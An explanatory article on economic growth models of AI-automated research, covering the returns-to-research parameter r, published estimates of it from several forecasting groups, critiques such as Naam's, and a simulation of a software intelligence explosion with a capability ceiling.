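# Growth models of AI-driven research automation and the limits on capability growth

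## How automated research feeds back into AI progress

Growth models of AI-driven research automation are mathematical models of how fast AI would improve once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Better AI does better research, which produces still better AI. Forecasters describe this loop with an equation, usually one that economists developed to explain economic growth, and use it to estimate how quickly the loop runs and where it stops. It might stop because of diminishing returns, a shortage of computing power, the months it takes to train a model, or eventually the physics of chips. Forecasters disagree about which limit comes first and, more importantly, about whether it comes before AI has overtaken human researchers or long after.

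The idea is much older than the current models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. Each successor might be harder to design than the last, so that the improvements are spread over centuries. Whether that happens depends on quantities that the growth models are meant to estimate.

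### Software, effective compute and the three loops

A developer can get a better AI system by using more computing power ("compute") or better software. Software here means every source of AI progress other than more compute: algorithms, training data, training methods, and tools that developers build around a finished model, such as code that lets it browse the web.

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so a company that learns to train the same model on half the chips has gained as much as one that bought twice the chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold, or one order of magnitude (OOM), a year. This comes from yearly increases of roughly fourfold in compute and threefold in algorithmic efficiency. The paper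 also estimates that three OOMs corresponded to one jump of the size of GPT-2 to GPT-3, or GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that pattern held, a forecast of "six OOMs from software" would mean two such jumps.

Some software progress doesn't fit this accounting easily. For example, a new training method may let a model do things that no earlier model could do with any amount of compute. The research organisation Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), counts a gain in capability as one doubling of software if it raises the AI's output of useful thinking as much as doubling its efficiency would. This convention is sensible, but nobody has a good way to measure such gains. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, acknowledge that it is unclear how to convert between the two kinds of progress.

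AI could raise effective compute through three loops, which Davidson and his co-authors separate by whose work AI takes over:

- In the software loop, AI replaces the researchers and engineers at AI companies, and the same chips do more.
- In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of firms like NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, and the same number of factories turns out better chips.
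- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories themselves, down to mining the raw materials, and the world gets more chips.

The loops differ greatly in how long one pass takes. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, and improvements made after training take much less time. New chip technology has to go into factories, which then need many months to produce a useful stock of chips. Building a new factory takes years. Software work is also entirely digital, and AI companies have the data on their own workflows, so Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate it first. Many models therefore hold the world's chips constant and include only the software loop. But a weak software loop wouldn't rule out rapid progress later. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, rapid software progress stalls after about three orders of magnitude,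 and the chip loops start slowly later on but eventually become extremely fast.

### The basic equation

A toy example from Forethought shows when automated research would speed up and when it would slow down. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings (2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + ...) takes eight months in total. If the number triples each time instead, from 2 to 6 to 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. Because the workforce doubles each round, progress speeds up if the work needed for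 the next doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

Most modellers express this balance with a law for the growth of ideas from the economist Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Jones was correcting earlier theories in which more researchers meant permanently faster growth, a prediction that didn't fit the record of the industrialised economies. The law is:

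dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, or in the AI case the level of software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ captures "stepping on toes", the loss from duplicated and badly coordinated work. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers get only about 1.5 times as much done. The exponent β captures ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes its role plainer, because the left side then becomes the proportional growth rate:

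growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With β = 0.5, software that is four times better grows half as fast in percentage terms for the same research effort.

So long as the researchers are human, L doesn't rise just because A does. Hold it constant and every doubling of A takes longer than the last (41% longer, with β = 0.5). To keep progress steady, L itself has to keep growing. If it grows at some constant rate g, the growth rate of A settles at (λ/β) · g. That ratio is what most of this literature calls r, the returns to software research:

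r = λ/β

r is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Because r also describes human research, forecasters can estimate it from historical data before research is fully automated.

When AI does the research, the amount of research labour, L, is no longer set from outside the growth model. It equals the computing power available to run AI, C, multiplied by how efficiently the software turns that power into thinking, A: L = C · A. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate around 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A model uses around 500,000 tokens on a run of up to eight hours at AI research tasks, so this capacity is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the frontier companies employ thousands. This figure depends on expert-level AI needing about as much computing power to run as today's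 models. Forethought points out that the first systems to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one, in which case ten million copies would only equal a few thousand people. That would lower the loop's starting speed but wouldn't affect whether it accelerates.

For that, put C · A in place of L:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

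With C constant, the growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. It falls if r is below 1 and stays the same if r is exactly 1.

The substitution assumes full automation, meaning that AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company, and that labour rises in proportion to A. The second assumption is nearly true by definition for gains in running efficiency, since if AI costs half as much to run, the same budget runs twice as many copies. For gains that make each copy smarter, Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable". The error could go either way, because many mediocre researchers may never match one brilliant one. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that such a model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, and not really one of intelligence. He regards it as something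 like a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Like the usual r, it is above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but the values aren't interchangeable. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 in the usual notation and 1.1 in his.

### Two worked cases

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use the equation to compare how long successive software doublings take. In the simple version here, which has no separate term for experiments, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

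If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2 and the multiplier is 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93. Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 times the length of the first. If ideas are somewhat harder to find, with β = 0.75 and λ unchanged, then r = 0.8 and the multiplier is 2^(0.15), or about 1.11. Each doubling then takes about 11% longer than the last, and the total time grows without limit.

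The table shows how long each case takes to reach a given improvement, in units of the first doubling time. The middle column has β = 0.6.

| Improvement in software | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 OOMs (10 doublings) | 7.5 | 10 | 17 |
| 6 OOMs (20 doublings) | 11 | 20 | 64 |
| 12 OOMs (40 doublings) | 14 | 40 | 575 |
| Unlimited | 15 | never | never |

If the first doubling took a month, a millionfold improvement would take 11 months in the first case and more than five years in the last. The first thousandfold would take 7.5 months and 17 months, respectively, so the cases would be hard to tell apart early on, especially with noisy measurements.

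Whether successive doublings get faster or slower depends on r, but λ also affects how quickly their pace changes. If r stays at 1.2 and stepping on toes is removed altogether (λ = 1, β = 0.83), each doubling takes 11% less time than the last instead of 7%, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 9 times as long as the first one. Software can still improve a lot in a year when r is below 1. In a Forethought example that ignores stepping on toes, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, and software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, to the current yearly gain from software, chips and spending together.

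### Exponential, faster than exponential, and singular

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same. It is faster than exponential when doubling times keep shrinking. The human population did this for a long time, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) show in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*: going from 200 million to 400 million people took about 1,100 years, going from 1.6 to 3.2 billion took 60, and the doubling after that took 40. (The growth rate has been falling since the late 1960s.)

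Singular growth is more extreme. The doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, so the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, called a singularity. In the basic equation, growth is singular whenever r stays above 1, because each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time of the last, and such a series always has a finite sum. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. If the doubling times fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, growth would accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date, because that series has no finite sum. Growth rates that climb from 10% a month to 20% to 30%, and continue that way, don't produce a singularity either. Ord also argues that the time each pass around the loop takes makes singular growth even harder to achieve.

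Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast. The infinity is usually read the way physicists read singularities in their own equations, as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that date. Proponents believe the curve may fit well for a while, and much improvement can happen in that time. In the r = 1.2 case, twelve OOMs of improvement come before the end of the fourteenth of the fifteen units of time, and the remaining growth to infinity happens in the last unit.

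The missing limit could be on the level of capability or on its rate of growth. If the level is limited, growth follows an S-curve and stops at a ceiling, either because software is as good as it can be on a given stock of chips or because models have learned all they can from the training data. Davidson and Houlden model a ceiling by lowering r a little with every doubling until it reaches zero. If only the rate is limited, capability can keep rising. For example, if AI can't complete a research cycle in less than some minimum time, and each cycle improves software by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential, perhaps with a very short doubling time. Davidson and colleagues think that effective compute might conceivably double every day or so at the theoretical maximum, about a hundred times the recent pace.

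A higher ceiling also allows a higher top speed, because growth can accelerate over more OOMs of progress. With r = 1.2 and λ = 0.6, the growth rate only doubles for every three OOMs. After the initial jump from automation, a ceiling six OOMs up would therefore allow at most a fourfold acceleration, and one twelve OOMs up at most sixteenfold. Both figures would be lower if r declines as capabilities approach the ceiling.

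Ord thinks a limit on the rate of progress is likely to arrive first. He sketches a sequence in which progress starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates for a period, becomes a much faster exponential at machine speed, and flattens only later as it nears a ceiling. He thinks even a constant speed-up could be dangerous, because if research ran ten times faster and never accelerated again, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

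## Estimates of the returns to software research

Since steady growth in the research workforce makes software grow r times as fast, forecasters can estimate r from history by dividing one growth rate by the other:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Suppose a type of AI software doubles in efficiency every 9 months, while the effort going into it doubles every 12. Its efficiency then doubles 12/9 times for each doubling of effort, so r is about 1.3. Nobody measures efficiency or effort directly. Most of the disagreement about r is over which proxies to use and how much past progress came from something other than researchers.

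### Computer vision and other fields

Most later work builds on a 2024 estimate by Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They studied computer vision, where the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They measured research effort by counting the people in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, who had published papers touching on both computer vision and deep learning. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), the Forethought paper that the toy example above came from, reports the result as a median r of 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th percentile of 2.4.

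Epoch's estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a class of logic problems. These estimates are weaker evidence about modern AI because the chess, linear programming and logic programs don't depend on deep learning, and the reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data rather than computing power. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by the roughly 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. They don't trust this estimate much.

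An r above 1 wouldn't be unusual for a technology. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's earlier estimate that the price of computing power halved five to seven times each time cumulative spending on hardware research doubled. But that spending paid for equipment and experiments as well as researchers, so the figure isn't directly comparable.

The computer-vision figure measures how quickly the compute needed for training falls, but the software loop depends more broadly on how much useful research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson therefore allow up to a doubling of r for improvements made after training and for faster thinking, and perhaps another doubling for gains in capability. They include improvements made after training partly because Anthropic informally estimated that these were worth a threefold yearly increase in training compute, about as much as better training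 algorithms. These adjustments bring their best guess for r to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while researchers' computing power was growing rapidly and the loop has to run without that growth.

### A tenfold acceleration in 1.5 years

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill compared existing estimates of software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models with the number of papers published in each field. The progress estimates give only an average rate, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that the rate was constant. A Bayesian analysis then gave central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9.

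Language models had the highest estimate, and only their 90% interval lies entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both are consistent with either slowing or accelerating progress.

Chan and colleagues work out how quickly AI progress would accelerate if these values held after full automation. Averaged across the three fields, the central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. To grow ten times faster, software has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total is:

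4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation is conservative in one way, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers start work. The high λ makes it less conservative. With λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is the reverse of the stepping-on-toes effect. If r stays the same but λ is 0.6, as in the worked cases above, the tenfold acceleration needs 20 doublings and takes about three years. There is no good evidence for 0.6 either. The calculation also ignores shortages of compute and data.

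### Davidson and Houlden's chain of adjustments

Davidson and Houlden begin with the computer-vision value of 1.4 and adjust it five times to reach the r of 1.2 that they use in their simulation.

1. From 1.4 to 2.8, for capability. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings in the number of AI copies would be equally useful. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They choose 2.
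2. From 2.8 to 4, for improvements after training. Fine-tuning, prompting and tools built around the model also make AI more useful, and the computer-vision data leave them out. Davidson and Houlden multiply by 1.45. They don't go higher partly because such improvements may run out if the underlying model stays the same.
3. From 4 to 3, for experiments. Growing compute has let researchers run more experiments of any given size each year, and in the scenario that growth stops.
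4. From 3 to 1.7, for the scale of hardware. As computers grew, researchers could look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet picked the low-hanging fruit. OpenAI measured image-recognition efficiency at a fixed level of performance, which partly removes this effect, and found a doubling time of 16 months against Epoch's 9. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16.
5. From 1.7 to 1.2, for progress before full automation. They assume that software is about ten OOMs from its ceiling and that r falls in equal steps to zero on the way there, losing 0.17 per OOM. About three OOMs of progress by 2030 would then take off 0.5.

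The multiplier of 1.45 and the cut from 4 to 3 are guesses. The other adjustments have some data behind them, but getting from the data to r takes judgement. In the hardware step, for example, OpenAI's figure covers 2012 to 2019 and Epoch's runs to 2022. The studies also used different methods, so hardware scale may explain only part of the gap. The last step depends on the distance to the ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden call a massive remaining uncertainty.

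The upward steps multiply r by almost three and the downward steps divide it by more than three, so the result is close to the starting value. This is a coincidence and doesn't make 1.2 more reliable. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives a little under a 60% chance that r is above 1.

Davidson and Houlden also check the result without the speculative conversion of capability into copies. They lower 1.4 to about 1 because better training efficiency doesn't reduce the cost of running a model by as much. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 for techniques that make finished models cheaper to run, such as storing their numbers at lower precision. They consider this consistent with 1.2. However, the check omits the three downward steps in the main chain, which together multiply r by 0.3. Applying them here would leave a value between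 0.3 and 0.6. So on their own numbers, the case for acceleration depends on AI getting smarter as well as cheaper.

### The growth of computing power

The most important correction is for the computing power used in experiments. Over the past decade, AI companies hired more researchers and also bought far more chips, so some of the progress that the simple ratio attributes to researchers must have come from the chips.

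Ho and Whitfill test this with figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They treat research input as a blend of labour L and experimental compute K, in which a 1% increase in compute raises research input by ε%. If labour accounts for the rest, the ratio becomes:

r = growth of software / (ε · growth of K + (1 − ε) · growth of L)

They find ε using a standard result from economics, that in competitive markets ε equals the share of the research budget spent on compute. They guess that this share is between 0.59 and 0.75, and use 0.67. OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year (a factor of 3.7), its staff at 0.85 (a factor of 2.3), and training efficiency at 1.1 (a factor of 3). The formula then gives 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

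This r still describes a world in which labour and compute grow together. In a software-only loop, compute stands still and only the AI workforce grows, which in this model multiplies r by 1 − ε, or about a third. The estimate from OpenAI's figures falls to about 0.3, and the estimates based on papers fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. All of them are then below 1, and progress would slow down after the initial jump from automation. (If labour can replace compute even less easily than this blend assumes, the loop can fail however large the uncorrected r is.)

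Davidson and Houlden cut r from 4 to 3 to correct for the same thing, but their cut is much smaller. It also looks too small for their own equation, which gives labour and experiments equal weight. Under that equation, r would have to be halved if researchers and compute had grown equally fast, and cut by more than half if compute had grown faster, as it did at OpenAI.

They choose a smaller correction because they think the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so companies can't run more of these experiments than they could before. If only such experiments matter, the historical record already shows what happens when the number of researchers grows but the number of useful experiments doesn't, so r needs no correction.

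The correction could range from none to a factor of three, depending on which experiments drive progress. This choice affects the estimate more than any other. If Davidson and Houlden divided by three at this step instead of cutting their estimate from 4 to 3, and left the other steps unchanged, their final estimate would be about 0.5.

Faster hardware may also have helped by making some software improvements more effective, apart from any effect on the number of experiments. Chan and colleagues cite Gundlach and co-authors' *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025) for evidence that some software improvements depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of training compute but relatively small ones at low levels. Efficiency estimates count the whole gain as software progress, although much of it would not have appeared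 if the stock of chips had stayed fixed. Davidson and Houlden's hardware step corrects for something similar, but nobody knows whether 9/16 is the right size for that correction in language models.

These corrections may also go too far. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and learn more from small runs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

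### What counts as effort and progress

Headcounts and paper counts are poor measures of research effort because ideas cross between fields and organizations. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision research, but a count of language-modeling papers would miss that research. Similarly, OpenAI's staff numbers leave out academics whose work the company used.

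The effect on r depends on how fast the missing effort grew. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies. If so, including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. Headcounts also don't reflect changes in researchers' average productivity. If a boom drew in less productive people, effective effort grew more slowly than headcount, which biases the estimate of r downward. But AI tools have also been making each researcher more productive, and leaving this out biases recent estimates upward.

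The measures of progress are no more precise. Epoch estimates that the training efficiency of language models doubles every 8 months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14. For a given growth in effort, r is almost three times as high at one end of this interval as at the other. A constant growth rate is also a strong assumption, since reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. These estimates are also about the compute needed to train AI, while the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on the compute needed to run it. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running AI.

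### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and acknowledges that the forecast could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

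Naam's figure describes the loop at its current strength, while people still do much of the research. It doesn't mean that r is 0.1 or 0.2, because r describes what happens once AI has replaced those people. The loop could be weak now because AI does too little of the work, even if the returns to that work are high.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, sums up Naam's case in four arguments:

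- AI can automate only short pieces of the research process so far, according to OpenAI's data.
- Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability should speed it up by less.
- For the same reason, faster progress takes exponentially more compute and money.
- AI progress shows no sign of accelerating.

The argument about short tasks concerns when full automation will arrive, and its evidence may go out of date quickly. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects AI to improve at AI research as it has at mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

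Research does face diminishing returns and rising costs, but the basic equation already includes both, so they don't show that r is below 1. Even with r = 1.4, the computer-vision workforce would have to double about every 13 months for efficiency to keep doubling every nine. One would therefore expect exponentially rising costs before either an explosion or a fizzle. The same applies to an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who, as Smith reports, find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find, but whether one happens depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows.

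More recent evidence weighs against Naam's argument that progress isn't accelerating. Smith cites a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic in which the evaluation organisation METR found an acceleration and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. This doesn't establish a high r, because progress can speed up while AI takes over a growing share of the work, then slow down once there is nothing left to take over.

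Naam also suggests that companies may need better AI just to maintain the pace of progress. This is a more serious problem for the high estimates of r, because if AI has already added a lot of research labour and progress has only held steady, the returns to that labour must be lower than headcount growth alone implies.

The figure of five to ten is also open to doubt. Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to a model from the Elasticity Institute, a group of economists. The investment firm Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* credits the group with *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, July 2026). In a research note for METR (2026), two of that paper's nine authors describe its parameter estimates as "very loose" and a first draft. They consider several ways an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but find overwhelming evidence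 for none of them and can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". The most uncertain part of their model is how much an increase in AI capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Chan and colleagues cite the same paper for nearly the opposite conclusion to Naam's, that the productivity gains from newer AI systems are probably approaching the threshold for an explosion.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

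Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of the existing data won't help much, and that researchers should run experiments instead. One proposal is to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much software progress each team makes. This would test the correction that now ranges from nothing to a factor of three. It would be less informative about β, because estimating β requires observing ideas get harder to find over time. A short trial could also make compute look more important than it is, since a team that suddenly loses most of its chips has had no time to adapt.

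Another proposal is to test how well algorithms that succeed in small training runs perform in larger ones. If small runs are a good guide, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could do most of their work in small experiments. If the ranking of algorithms often changes with scale, they would need large experiments, and r in a software-only loop would be lower. Eth and Davidson suggest also asking, historically, whether growing hardware made advances such as the transformer possible.

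Ho and Whitfill also want to measure how much past software progress came from better data. Existing studies infer this from published models, whose algorithms and data changed at the same time. A controlled experiment could change one and hold the other constant. If most of the gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

The obstacle is that testing whether an algorithm works at the frontier takes about as much compute as training a frontier model, and only a few companies have that much. Those companies also hold records that would help without new experiments. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Their reports would replace Ho and Whitfill's guess that compute takes 59% to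 75% of the budget. METR also says AI companies could release many more useful facts, and the July paper includes a wish list.

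## A model of the software loop with a ceiling

If r stays at 1.2, progress in the basic equation accelerates without end. To estimate how much progress the loop would produce before it ran down, Davidson and Houlden added a ceiling on software and let r fall as software improved toward it. They conclude that the loop would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and that it is somewhat unlikely (about 20%) to compress more than ten years into that time.

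The simulation begins when an AI company fully automates its research, and it holds the company's computing power constant from then on. This makes the forecast conservative, because companies would probably keep buying chips. The simulation also leaves out any slowdown to understand the new systems, make them safe or check for legal risk, which makes the forecast less conservative.

### The equations

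The worked cases above left out experiments. The full version has a research input R, which blends labour L with the computing power for experiments K:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

R = L^α · K^(1−α)

As before, A is the level of software, λ captures stepping on toes and β captures ideas getting harder to find. The new exponent α is the weight of labour in research. If α is 0.5, quadrupling labour doubles the research input. In this equation, more labour can always make up for missing compute, though less and less efficiently.

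With AI doing the research, L is proportional to A, while K is constant. The growth rate then becomes:

growth rate of A = constant · A^(λα−β)

Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden rewrite this with two quantities that are easier to estimate:

p = λα

r = λα/β

The returns to parallel labour, p, are how many times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of labour suddenly doubles. With p = 0.3, twice as many AI researchers make progress about 1.23 times as fast. The returns to software research, r, mean the same as before, except that the α in the formula now accounts for computing power staying constant. The multiplier on each doubling time is 2^(p(1/r−1)), which is below 1 whenever r is above 1.

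For the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden subtract the same amount from r each time software doubles, and choose that amount so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is N doublings away, the whole simulation consists of four steps, repeated for each doubling i:

- software(i+1) = 2 · software(i)
- time(i+1) = time(i) + doubling time(i)
- doubling time(i+1) = doubling time(i) · 2^(p(1/r(i)−1))
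- r(i+1) = r(i) − r(0)/N

Since p doesn't change, a falling r means a rising β, so ideas get harder to find at an increasing rate. β has doubled by halfway to the ceiling and goes to infinity at the ceiling. Acceleration ends when r drops below 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r(0) of the distance to the ceiling. That is a sixth of the way for a starting r of 1.2 and 60% of the way for 2.5.

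No data specifically support a straight-line decline, and Davidson and Houlden say this assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse long before the ceiling, for instance because further gains need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

### The four inputs

The simulation is a Monte Carlo, meaning that it runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

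| Input | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the ceiling is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. The other inputs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The range for r comes from the chain of adjustments to the computer-vision estimate, and the range for the ceiling comes from a comparison with how efficiently the human brain learns.

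The median p of 0.3 is the product of λ = 0.6, as in the worked cases above, and α = 0.5, which gives labour and experiments equal weight. Davidson and Houlden draw p and r independently, even though both contain λα, so a high draw of p with the same r implies that ideas get harder to find faster. They defend this on the grounds that the historical data are about r, so if labour is more productive than they thought, β must also be higher for the model to fit the data.

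### How large the first jump would be

A company could automate its research by replacing each person with one slightly better AI or with a million much better ones, so the starting speed depends on what "full automation" means. Davidson and Houlden assume 30 AI copies of each researcher, equally skilled and thinking 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. A company with 1,000 researchers would get roughly that increase from chips that could run the equivalent of a million people.

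The choice is partly for convenience. With a much weaker definition, the simulation would start early and slowly, and would leave out the growth in computing power that would speed up progress in the meantime. With a much stronger one, a large part of the explosion would have happened before the simulation started.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who considered the same scenario of 30 copies at 30 times the speed. They thought overall AI progress might be between 2 and 20 times faster, and the geometric mean of their answers was 5. Davidson and Houlden double this to get 10 for software alone, on the grounds that software accounts for only half of overall progress. If compute kept contributing at the same rate as before, software would need to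 go 9 times faster. When the same people estimated the gains from each source separately, such as fewer bugs and more small experiments, the mean was 14, or 28 for software alone.

The same five people gave answers that differed almost threefold depending on how the interviewers put the question. They weren't a representative sample. Forethought found them through its own professional networks and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interview scenario was also more favorable than the simulation, because computing power kept growing at its recent rate and the company had enough extra to run all the copies. Even so, most of the researchers named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint.

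Another estimate uses interviews by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The researchers they interviewed thought they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. From this and some further assumptions, the forecasters calculated that software progress would be 21 times faster with 30 copies of each researcher, each working at 30 times the speed.

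Davidson and Houlden also put the 900-fold increase through their own equation. Copies duplicate some of each other's work (the "stepping on toes" effect), so 30 times as many researchers speed up progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Faster thinking duplicates no work, so thinking 30 times as fast contributes 30^0.5, or 5.5. The product is about 15. The split between copies and speed matters, because if the company instead used the same chips to run 900 ordinary-speed copies of each researcher, the equation would give only 900^0.3, or 7.7.

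The median of 8 is deliberately lower than most of these figures because AI systems that fall short of full automation will already have sped up research and found many of the easier improvements, leaving fewer for their successors. The speed-up also depends heavily on how capable the AI is. *AI 2027* forecast a fivefold speed-up from an AI that matches the best human programmers, and a 417-fold speed-up from one that is better than any human at AI research.

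### The median case by hand

Before automation, software doubles every 3 months in this model. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch's estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months, and shorten this to 6 months to include improvements made after training. They then halve it to 3 because they count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, as in their estimate of r. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes 3/8 of a month, or about 11 days.

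The ceiling is 11 years of progress away. Davidson and Houlden give a conversion rate of four doublings per year, so the ceiling is 44 doublings away and r falls by 1.2/44, or about 0.027, with each doubling.

The second doubling takes 2^(0.3(1/1.2−1)) = 2^(−0.05), or 0.966 times as long as the first. By then r has fallen to 1.17, so the third takes 0.970 times as long as the second. r is 1.01 after seven doublings and 0.98 after eight, so the ninth doubling is the quickest, at just under 10 days, and each later one takes longer than the one before it.

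At its fastest, progress is only about 16% faster than on the first day, so almost all of the speed comes from the initial jump. Software doubles 26 times in the first year, which would have taken six and a half years at the old pace. Because compute used to supply the other half of AI progress, Davidson and Houlden would count this as a little over three years of overall progress. In the median case, the loop does slightly worse over the year than a steady eightfold speed-up with no feedback, which would have produced 32 doublings, because the slowdown after the eighth doubling outweighs the brief acceleration before it.

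### Why the shape of the cap matters

Alternatively, r could stay at 1.2 until progress stops abruptly at the forty-fourth doubling. The table compares this with the case where r falls, using the same starting speed, p and ceiling.

| Doublings completed | Falling r at that point | Time taken with falling r | Time taken with constant r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.98 | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 20 | 0.65 | 7.3 months | 5.5 months |
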